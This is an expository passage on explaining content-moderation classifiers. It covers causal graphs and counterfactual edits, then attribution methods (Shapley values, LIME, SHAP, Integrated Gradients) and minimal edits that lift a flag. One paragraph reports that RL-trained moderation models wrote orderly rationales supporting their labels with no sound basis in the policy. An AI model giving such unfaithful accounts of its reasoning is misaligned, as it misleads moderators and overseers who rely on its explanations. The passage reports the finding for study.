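# Causal explanations of content-moderation classifiers: counterfactual text edits, causal graphs and their reliability

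## What it means to ask why a text was flagged

A content-moderation classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to break a rule, such as a rule against hate speech, threats or harassment. Platforms, publishers and AI companies use classifiers because people post far more than human moderators can read. When the estimate is high enough, the classifier flags the text, and the platform may then remove the post, hold it for a moderator or penalise its author. The author, the moderator and the engineer who maintains the classifier all have reasons to ask why the text was flagged. A causal explanation describes how the verdict would have changed if the text had been different in some way.

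Methods for producing such explanations come from natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) and causal inference, which addresses questions such as whether a drug cures a disease. Researchers have tested many of these methods on restaurant reviews, medical posts and CVs rather than on content moderation, and results from one kind of text may not hold for another.

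### From text to score to flag

Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017, became the standard classifier of this kind in research. It gives each comment it receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and reports a peak load of 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

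A classifier gives a text a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold that the site's operator chose. The Perspective plugin for Discourse forum software has one threshold for flagging a post and another for asking the author to confirm before publishing it. An affectionate sentence containing a swear word reaches the default threshold for the plugin's standard toxicity model but not for its "severe toxicity" model, so whether the forum flags it depends on which model the operator selects. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Perspective score does not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are or how many annotators would agree, so a score of 0.81 does not mean that 81 in 100 readers would object.

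Many content-moderation classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as Google's BERT is a language model first trained to guess hidden words in a large body of text. Developers then add a small output layer and continue the training on posts that people have labelled as violating or harmless. To score a new post, the program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through layers that adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. The output layer reduces the result to a single score between 0 and 1. The process has no written rule to look up, and because the layers mix the tokens, a word's effect on the score depends on its context.

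Newer systems put the rule into a prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the set-up they use at Meta. The prompt joins an instruction, the text of the policy and the content under review, and the language model assigns a probability to the label "violation". The flag follows if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ,

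where τ is a threshold that the developers set on validation data to reach the precision or recall they want. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) adds precedents to the prompt: ten labelled posts for each kind of violation, and ten safe ones for contrast. In a system like that, part of what produced a verdict lies outside the post, in the wording of the policy or in the choice of precedents. An explanation that varies only the post has to hold the rest of the prompt fixed, and it can reveal nothing about what the rest contributed.

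Prompted models also tend to give less informative scores. Liu and colleagues found that when the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already. Their remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and average over them. *FlexGuard* (2026) points out that developers train most moderators built on language models to answer "safe" or "unsafe" rather than to give a graded score. It proposes a continuous risk score instead, mainly so that platforms of different strictness can each set their own threshold. A graded score is also useful for explanation, because a verdict alone hides any change in the score that doesn't cross the threshold.

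### An invented example

Suppose someone posts "I am a Muslim woman and I am sick of this traffic", and a classifier with a threshold of 0.50 gives it a score of 0.81. The post, the classifier and all four scores below are invented.

| Version of the sentence | Score | Flag at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | yes |
| "Christian" in place of "Muslim" | 0.34 | no |
| "tired" in place of "sick" | 0.62 | yes |
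| Both changes | 0.12 | no |

Changing the religion lowers the score by 0.47 and removes the flag. Changing "sick" lowers the score by 0.19 but leaves the flag in place, so "sick" would look irrelevant if the classifier gave only verdicts. Making both changes lowers the score by 0.69, slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.66. There are several defensible ways to divide such a total among the words, including Shapley values, which come from game theory.

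### Three different questions

The question "Why did the classifier flag this post?" can be about the score, the training or the rule, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Asking why a text received its score means asking which of its features led an already trained classifier to output 0.81 rather than a lower number. Attribution methods, counterfactual edits and estimates of concept effects all address this question.

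Why a text was flagged can also be a question about training, about how the classifier came to respond to those features. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine, in which a classifier learns to recognise a diagnosis from patient records pooled from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how they format their notes, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting, and its accuracy drops at a hospital that was not in the training data. Bias against identity terms is a similar problem in moderation. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it names an identity. Outsiders could measure such disparities in Perspective but could not trace them to a source, because Jigsaw left the annotators, data sources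 and labelling procedure largely undocumented.

Whether the post breaks the rule depends on the policy and on what the post means. The complaint about traffic breaks no rule against hate speech, whatever its score. Even the labels used to train a classifier can differ from the rule that users see. Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues show that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label when only one of these conditions held. Perspective also scores a comment without the conversation around it, so the speaker, the target and the thread cannot explain the score, although they may determine whether the comment is abusive. Compliance with the rule also cannot be checked mechanically, as a compiler checks code. Liu and colleagues observe that moderation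 has no comparable "safety compiler" to audit each step of an argument about a policy.

A good explanation of the score can also lead people to ask why the model scores text this way and whether the flag was right. If replacing one religion with another changes the score by 0.47 and the policy doesn't distinguish between them, the engineer has reason to examine the training data and the moderator has reason to overrule the flag.

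### Causes as interventions

To say that the word "Muslim" caused a post to be flagged is to make a claim about how the classifier would have treated the post without that word. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed the most widely used formal treatment of such claims, which is based on the structural causal model (SCM). *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines an SCM by two sets of variables, V and U, and a set of functions. The model explains the variables in V and takes those in U as given background conditions, often called noise. Each variable in V has an equation, vᵢ = fᵢ(v, u), that determines its value from the other variables and the noise. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it gives the causal graph.

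For moderation the smallest useful graph has three nodes:

concept C → text X → score S

C is a property that the text expresses, here the religion the author mentions. The equations are C = f_C(U_C), X = f_X(C, U_X) and S = f(X), where f is the classifier. U_X stands for everything else that shaped the post, such as the traffic, the author's mood and her habit of writing "sick" instead of "tired". The last equation has no noise term because an ordinary classifier always gives the same text the same score. A language model that samples its reasoning would need a noise term.

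An intervention, written do(C = c′), replaces the equation for C with the constant c′ and leaves all other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting posts in which C already equals c′, because whatever led the author of such a post to mention one religion may also have affected other aspects of her writing.

A counterfactual goes further and asks about one post that already exists. Pearl computes it in three steps:

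1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background noise. From the original sentence one infers a woman, a traffic jam and a preference for the word "sick".
2. Action: replace the equation for C with the new value, do(C = Christian).
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward with the inferred noise. Out comes "I am a Christian woman and I am sick of this traffic", and the classifier gives it 0.34.

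The resulting text, with every background condition unchanged, is a structural counterfactual. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that without the abduction step, the same procedure answers an interventional question, and the result describes a whole population. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) contrasts average effects with hypothetical alternatives for a specific case. A company auditing its classifier wants to know how mentioning Islam affects scores in general, while the woman in the traffic jam wants to know how it affects the score of her own post. That effect may be large even when the average is small.

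Nobody knows the function f_X in the second equation, which turns a person's religion and circumstances into a sentence. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including how the noise enters. Perhaps the author mentions her religion only because she belongs to a minority. Under that model, a Christian woman in the same traffic jam would have written "I am sick of this traffic", and the right comparison is that shorter sentence's score, which may be quite different from 0.34. We cannot tell from the original post alone which model is correct.

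Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the problem by constructing the process that generates the texts. They write down the causal graph and the equations for the concepts, add template texts and invented personas as noise, and have a language model write the final text with its randomness switched off. Since they know every equation, they can change one concept, keep the noise fixed and generate the exact structural counterfactual. The drawback is that the texts are synthetic. The datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction, and none comes from a platform's moderation queue.

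### Words can be swapped, concepts have no switch

Causal inference is usually hard because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Pearl gives the example of patients who recovered after treatment. No experiment can measure what fraction of them would have stayed ill without it, because no patient can go through the same illness both with and without treatment.

Anyone with access to a classifier can submit the original post, then an edited one, and compare the scores. Feder and colleagues observe that, for explanations of a model's predictions, the causal system under study is the predictor itself. An experimenter can therefore test the text's effect on the score directly, by replacing, deleting or moving any word as often as the query budget allows, without assuming anything about why people write what they write.

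The experiment needs a classifier that stays the same between queries. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and Hartmann and colleagues cite the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that researchers use to test language models. Rescoring the collection with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. If someone had scored an original text in one year and its edited version in another, the difference would combine the effects of the edit and the retraining. Hartmann and colleagues are preserving Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so old results can still be studied, but nobody will be able to score new edits of those snippets once the service closes.

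A researcher has no such freedom with the arrow from concept to text. In a table of loan applicants, a researcher can change the entry for religion and leave the other columns alone, but text has no columns. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), who studied hate-speech classifiers, write in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that each feature is a word in context, with no obvious way to "flip" it. The invented post makes the edit look easy because a single word conveys the religion. A longer post might convey it through a first name, a mosque, a fast and a headscarf, and changing only some of these produces a text that hardly anyone would write. Other concepts, such as a threat, may not correspond to any particular word.

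How far an edit should go is partly a matter of definition. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning an American text into a British one. "Colors" must become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if one regards the text's subject matter as an effect of where its author lives. The classifier can score either version, but each score helps estimate a different effect.

### Why a correlation is not an effect

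Comparing average scores across a large archive of posts, for example between those that mention Muslims and those that mention Christians, requires no editing but can mislead about causes. Feder and colleagues give the example of a forum on which posts under a female icon receive fewer likes. Users who choose that icon may write more often about topics that are less popular with the wider audience, which could explain the difference even if the icon has no effect. The topic is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the thing under study and the outcome.

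An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a classifier ignores religion and gives 0.80 to any post with an insult and 0.10 to any post without one. On some forum, 60 percent of the posts that mention Muslims contain an insult, because those posts cluster in threads about terrorism, where insults of all kinds are common. Among posts that mention Christians, the share is 20 percent. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.52 for posts that mention Muslims and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.24 for posts that mention Christians. The gap is 0.28, although changing the religion in any of these posts would not change its score. In the graph, the thread is a fourth node with arrows into both the concept and the text. Methods that estimate concept effects from existing posts have to adjust for such variables, and they can adjust only for those that researchers have identified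 and measured.

An experiment can introduce the same confusion. To test whether an identity term is enough to trigger a flag, researchers can keep the term and have a language model write new text around it. But a model that has learned from hateful posts may produce hateful text when given the term. A good classifier will flag that text because it is hateful, and the researchers will wrongly attribute the flag to the term. To avoid this, Balkır and colleagues trained their generator only on posts labeled neutral.

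### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince readers and still be wrong about the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model's answer was right.

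In the invented example, a tool that highlighted "sick" would look sensible because "sick of" expresses disgust, which moderators look for, while one that highlighted "Muslim" would look like it was malfunctioning. Yet the swaps show that the religion changes the score more than twice as much. A moderator who trusted the plausible highlight might uphold the flag as an understandable reaction to harsh language and never learn that the author's religion was decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg have the same worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They consider this possibly the worst case.

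Moderation models can produce such explanations as a by-product of training. Liu and colleagues first taught their models with worked examples and then rewarded them for reaching the correct label. The models went on to write orderly rationales that supported the label but had no sound basis in the policy text. The measurements came partly from another language model acting as judge, so the exact rates deserve some caution. (They also use "faithfulness" in another sense, for how well a model follows its instructions.)

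Readers' approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful, because readers respond to plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgements of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They also reject improved user performance as a test, and illustrate why with an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

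The remaining tests are indirect and rest on assumptions that can fail. Heat-maps over words, for example, rely on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. The invented classifier departs from this a little, since the change of religion contributes 0.47 next to "sick" and 0.50 next to "tired". Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which a given method fails, so they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of passing or failing it outright. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

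Causal methods give a firmer test of an explanation by changing the text, measuring the effect on the score, and comparing the explanation with that measurement. Toker and colleagues judge explanations this way. The test cannot distinguish between two classifiers that work differently inside but give identical scores on every text. This seldom matters to someone who wants to know what in her post led to the flag, but an engineer who wants to repair the classifier may need to look inside it.

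There are three competing approaches to explaining why a text was flagged. Attribution gives each word a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. Counterfactual editing looks for a small change to the text that would remove the flag, and presents the changed text as the explanation. Concept-effect estimation uses a causal graph to estimate how much the score would change if the post expressed a different religion, tone or topic, while everything that doesn't depend on that concept stayed the same.

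## The case for scoring each word's contribution

A person who learns that her post scored 0.81 will probably ask first which words were responsible. Attribution scores every word, including words nobody suspected. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on unseen posts. The word scores showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. An engineer who tested only the words she suspected would probably not have tried "Posting". The task was topic classification, but a moderation classifier can pick up accidental cues in the same way.

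### Removing words one at a time or in groups

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, removes or replaces one word, scores the text again and records how much the score drops. In the invented example, "Muslim" gets 0.47 and "sick" gets 0.19, which add up to slightly less than the drop when both words change.

The discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose a comment contains two slurs, and the classifier gives 0.90 to any comment with at least one slur and 0.10 to all others. Removing only one slur leaves the score at 0.90, so occlusion gives each slur zero, although removing both would lower the score by 0.80.

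Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game, avoid this. They average a word's effect over every order in which one could restore the words of the original text, starting from a baseline text in which all of them have been replaced. For a text with a set N of n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

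Here v(S) is the score when the words in S keep their original form and the others are replaced. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. With "Muslim" and "sick" as the two features, and the version with "Christian" and "tired" as the baseline, there are only two orders:

φ(Muslim) = ½ (0.81 − 0.34) + ½ (0.62 − 0.12) = 0.485

φ(sick) = ½ (0.81 − 0.62) + ½ (0.34 − 0.12) = 0.205

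The two values sum to 0.69, which is exactly 0.81 − 0.12. In the example with the slurs, each slur gets 0.40.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave this calculation its main theoretical support. It considers all explanations that represent a score as a sum of contributions and requires three properties. The contributions must add up to the actual score, a missing feature must get zero, and a word's contribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the word matters at least as much in every context. Only Shapley values have all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a 2025 thesis, reformulates the definitions and proves this result formally.

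### Estimating the values for longer posts

A post of 30 words has 2³⁰ possible subsets, more than a billion, so nobody computes its Shapley values exactly. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works from a sample:

1. Create many versions of the post, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Ask the classifier to score each version.
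3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, allowing only a set number of words to have a non-zero coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation.

If the classifier is far from linear even near the original post, no linear model can describe it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled versions of the post and show the user this measurement with the explanation.

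SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, uses nearly the same regression as LIME with different weights. A version of the text that keeps k of the n words gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Versions that keep nearly all of the words or hardly any get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression yields the Shapley values, or an estimate of them if it uses only a sample of the versions. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and its coefficients need not add up to the score.

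### Integrated Gradients

Someone with access to the network can use its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each number in the input. A gradient computed only at the post being classified can mislead, because a score that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the function to 1.

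Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions for each number in its list. The words' attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, which brings it within 5 percent, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

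Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function such as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. Suppose both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and the point to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that natural requirements single out Integrated Gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of requirements that do single it out within a class of methods, so mathematical requirements narrow the choice of method but don't settle it.

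All of these numbers also depend on the baseline. The 0.485 for "Muslim" is relative to "Christian". If the baseline had been "Jewish", and the classifier had given that version 0.78, changing the religion alone would have lowered the score by 0.03 instead of 0.47. Sundararajan and colleagues reply that people always assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. On this view, choosing a baseline is part of choosing the question. The reply works when users can see and understand the baseline, but it works less well for the one Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text, a list of zeros that represents no word.

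### Replacing an input is an intervention

Attribution uses no causal graph of how posts come to be written, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is already causal in a narrow sense. They distinguish a feature of the real world from the corresponding input to the program. Normally the two match, but an experimenter can feed the program something else. The inputs cause the output, because the program computes the output from them, and overwriting an input is an intervention in Pearl's sense. If we fix some inputs T at the values x_T, the expected score is

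E[S | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs vary as they normally do, regardless of x_T.

The argument matters in practice for SHAP, which averages over possible replacements for the words it leaves out. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using replacements drawn from cases that match the words still in place. Since that is hard to compute, their software approximates it by drawing replacements independently of those words. Janzing and colleagues show that the approximation is the right choice and the definition is wrong. Their example is a function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the definition gives each feature 0.25, while the approximation gives 0.5 to x₁ and zero to x₂.

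In moderation, x₁ could be an insult and x₂ a mention of Muslims, on a forum where the two always occur together. The mention doesn't affect the classifier's score, but SHAP as originally defined would attribute part of the score to it, which is the same mistake as treating a correlation in an archive of posts as an effect. SHAP with independent replacements would attribute none of the score to the mention.

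The causal claim covers only the words that the classifier receives, not what those words reflect, such as the writer's religion. The woman in the traffic jam could learn how much the word "Muslim" contributed to her score. If she had also mentioned a mosque and a headscarf, each of those words would have its own contribution, and the contributions would not necessarily add up to the effect of her religion.

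### Texts that nobody would write

Removing words without regard to the rest of the sentence produces texts such as "I a woman am of traffic". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show why this is a problem with the example of a classifier that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a verdict, a program replaces the word with a mask, a special symbol that stands for a missing word, and compares the scores. But the classifier's training data contained no masks, so its score for one depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers with which training began, and these affect every explanation.

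Hase and colleagues themselves accept that, for a single trained classifier, there is no doubt about what caused the drop in the score, because the experimenter replaced the words and changed nothing else. Janzing's causal argument therefore still holds. But people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and it may not do so when the text is unnatural.

The choice of replacement also affects the classifier's accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on two tasks, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell least when they masked the removed words or blocked the network from attending to them. Replacing words with lists of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking did, which is also a reason to avoid zeros as a baseline for Integrated Gradients.

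Their main remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well, by adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed. Across six datasets, this raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points. None of the six contained moderation data. Also, only the developer can use this remedy, and the explanations it produces describe the retrained classifier, not the one that flagged the post.

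### Use on moderation classifiers

Much of attribution's appeal to a platform is practical. It scores every word, requires no causal graph, and takes a predictable amount of computation.

| Method | Work for a 30-word post | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31 queries | scores only |
| LIME | as many queries as the user chooses, often thousands | scores only |
| Kernel SHAP | as many queries as the user chooses | scores only |
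| Integrated Gradients | about 20 to 300 gradient calculations | the network itself |

Ribeiro and colleagues took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a classification using 5,000 sampled versions of the input, but their classifier was much simpler than today's language models.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a moderation classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 news sites. The classifier was right on 94 percent of 4,000 test comments, but most of those comments were harmless. Of the 314 comments it flagged, 118 were labeled non-toxic in the dataset, and it missed 120 of the 316 labeled toxic.

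When the classifier correctly flagged a comment, SHAP gave high scores to explicit insults and emotionally loaded words. In false positives, the high scores sometimes fell on a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". In toxic comments that the classifier missed, the scores were low and spread over many words. A moderator might therefore learn to be suspicious of a flag that depends on one word.

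Integrated Gradients spread its scores more widely than SHAP did. Dhara and Sheth interpret this as a sign that Integrated Gradients captures more of the context, but the spread could also be noise. In one harmless comment, the word "to" received the third-highest score. Dhara and Sheth chose the examples by hand, favouring confident predictions, and did not measure faithfulness. The examples therefore suggest patterns to look for, but they don't show how common those patterns are or which method is more accurate.

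Attribution can also summarise thousands of decisions. For *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, some of them censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They trained language models to predict which tweets each country had censored, and the best reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 93 out of 100. They then used SHAP to list the 20 most influential terms for each country. The German and French lists included references to the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the Turkish list included a controversial television series, "After Daesh".

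These lists explain a model that imitates the censors, who may have had other reasons. If a government objected to an account and blocked everything on it, the model could learn to predict the blocking from the account's usual topics. Yadav and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations written by language models, but not the SHAP results. The lists are best read as leads for further investigation.

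### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some popular methods are not guaranteed to show how the score would respond if a feature changed, which is what many users want to know. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline. It is linear if, when a classifier adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Occlusion and LIME are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them.

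The proof assumes that the features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the classifier belongs to a family flexible enough to take almost any shape, such as neural networks of reasonable size. Completeness makes an attribution depend on how the classifier behaves all the way out to the baseline. Altering the classifier far from the input can therefore give the attribution any value without changing the classifier's behaviour near the input. As a result, two classifiers can give a feature the same attribution even though raising that feature slightly would raise one score and lower the other. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not increase the score, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it. A user who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of predicting these effects better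 than by random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for classifiers trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. The theorems do not rule out success when the classifier is linear or when users know enough about it to exclude the troublesome shapes.

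Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, and words do not vary continuously. They state that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but they do not write out the extension. A position in a sentence that could hold any of thousands of words seems to qualify, while a choice between "Muslim" and "Christian" does not. Even with only two options, a Shapley value is an average over contexts, so it may not match the effect of a particular edit. Each slur in the earlier example gets 0.40, yet deleting one of them does not change the score.

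Their alternative is to choose a specific question and query the classifier directly. Testing whether replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would remove the flag takes one query, while checking whether any of ten features affects the score can take about 20,000 if the features vary continuously and the user wants a guarantee.

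## The case for editing the text until the flag is lifted

Bilodeau and colleagues advise asking the classifier one specific question, which leads to a different form of explanation, a second text that is close to the first but that the classifier does not flag. The woman in the traffic jam can submit that text herself and see the result, so she does not have to trust the method that produced it. She cannot check an attribution this way, because no single query returns the Shapley value of 0.485 for "Muslim".

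In the invented example, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" is such an edit because it lifts the flag. Replacing "sick" with "tired" leaves the score above the threshold, so it doesn't qualify.

### Searching for a smallest set of words

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defined this idea precisely for text, in the setting of online advertising. Companies do not want their ads to appear beside pornography, hate speech or bomb-making instructions, so advertising firms run classifiers over web pages and keep ads off the pages they flag. A publisher who loses income this way will want to know why. A list of thousands of word scores is a poor explanation, partly because it does not show which combination of words led to the decision.

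Their explanation is a set of words. Take a document D that contains the words W and that the classifier C puts in class c. A set E explains the decision if

1. E ⊆ W (the words are in the document),
2. C(D∖E) ≠ c (removing all of them changes the class), and
3. C(D∖E′) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E.

The third condition means that the set contains no unnecessary words. For the earlier comment with two slurs, the explanation is the pair, so the comment's author learns that both must be removed. Neither occlusion nor Shapley values made that clear.

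Testing every combination is out of the question for most documents. A page with 100 different words has 161,700 sets of three words and more than 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost therefore use a search that follows the most promising lead:

1. Remove each word in turn and record the new score. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation by itself.
2. Among the sets tried so far that did not change the class, take the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards a change. Try adding each remaining word to it.
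3. Record every set that changes the class, and skip any larger set that contains it.
4. Return to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

For a linear classifier, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score, no explanation is smaller than the first one this search finds. Removing the k words with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as removing any other k words, so if removing them doesn't change the class, removing any other k words won't either. This is not guaranteed for other classifiers. Martens and Provost checked how much this mattered by trying to replace groups of words in each explanation with smaller groups. Fewer than 1 percent of the explanations got shorter, by one word, and the extra search took up to two hours per explanation.

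### Web pages with adult content

Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a company that screens pages for advertisers. This task is close to content moderation, though the rule concerned pornography rather than hate speech. The classifiers were support vector machines, an older technique, and they used the frequency of each word but ignored word order. The linear version classified 96.2 percent of the test pages correctly and the nonlinear version 93.3 percent.

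With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search explained 84 percent of the linear classifier's decisions. The smallest explanation for a page averaged 15.1 words and took about three seconds to find. For the nonlinear classifier, the search explained 82 percent of decisions, and the smallest explanation averaged 11.1 words. Finding it took almost three minutes, mainly because each query took longer.

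Fifteen words is a long explanation, but a fixed list of suspicious words would have to be far longer. Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 of the classifier's most heavily weighted words to explain even half of its decisions from one list, because the revealing words varied so much from page to page. Some words in the explanations seemed odd at first, such as "welcome" and "enter", which appeared because many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

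The search did better on mistaken flags than on correct ones, which is useful because people are most likely to contest mistakes. It explained 90.3 percent of the linear classifier's false positives, using 9.2 words on average, against 76.0 percent and 15.3 words for true positives. Some supposed false positives were labelling errors: the explanation listed words such as "hardcore", "nudity" and "explicit", and the page evidently did contain adult content. The search can also work in reverse, on adult pages that the classifier missed. The classifier would have flagged one such page if it had not contained the words "watch" and "bikini".

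When the search found nothing, it was usually because the page contained so many words supporting its classification that removing 30 of them did not change it. The same must be true of a post that is abusive from beginning to end. No small edit would lift the flag, and to avoid misleading users, a tool has to report this instead of offering a rewrite that has little to do with the original.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

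Deletion suits a classifier that only counts words. An encoder reads the words in context, and deleting some of them can produce the broken sentences that Hase and colleagues warned about. Later methods therefore replace words, usually with the help of a language model. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

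x_cf = argmin over z of c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x).

Here x is the original text, z is a candidate edit, f gives the classifier's verdict, and c is a combined penalty for whatever one wants to avoid, such as a large change in meaning.

MiCE, a mask-and-infill method that Alexis Ross and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to change, masks them and has a language model fill the gaps. Polyjuice, from the same year, instead uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write the whole altered text. Bhan and colleagues compare such generators with paraphrasing systems built to clean up toxic comments. The paraphrasing systems remove toxicity well but tend to lose the rest of the meaning.

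All of these methods use a language model to edit the text, and it may change more than intended. If it replaces "Muslim" and also softens the tone, the new text may still lift the flag, but the drop in the score is not due to changing the religion alone.

### TIGTEC and toxic comments

TIGTEC (token importance guided text counterfactuals) is a mask-and-infill method that Bhan and colleagues applied to toxicity. It works as follows:

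1. An attribution method scores every token in the toxic text. Bhan and colleagues tried Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the network's own attention weights.
2. The program masks an important token, and a language model of the BERT type proposes replacements.
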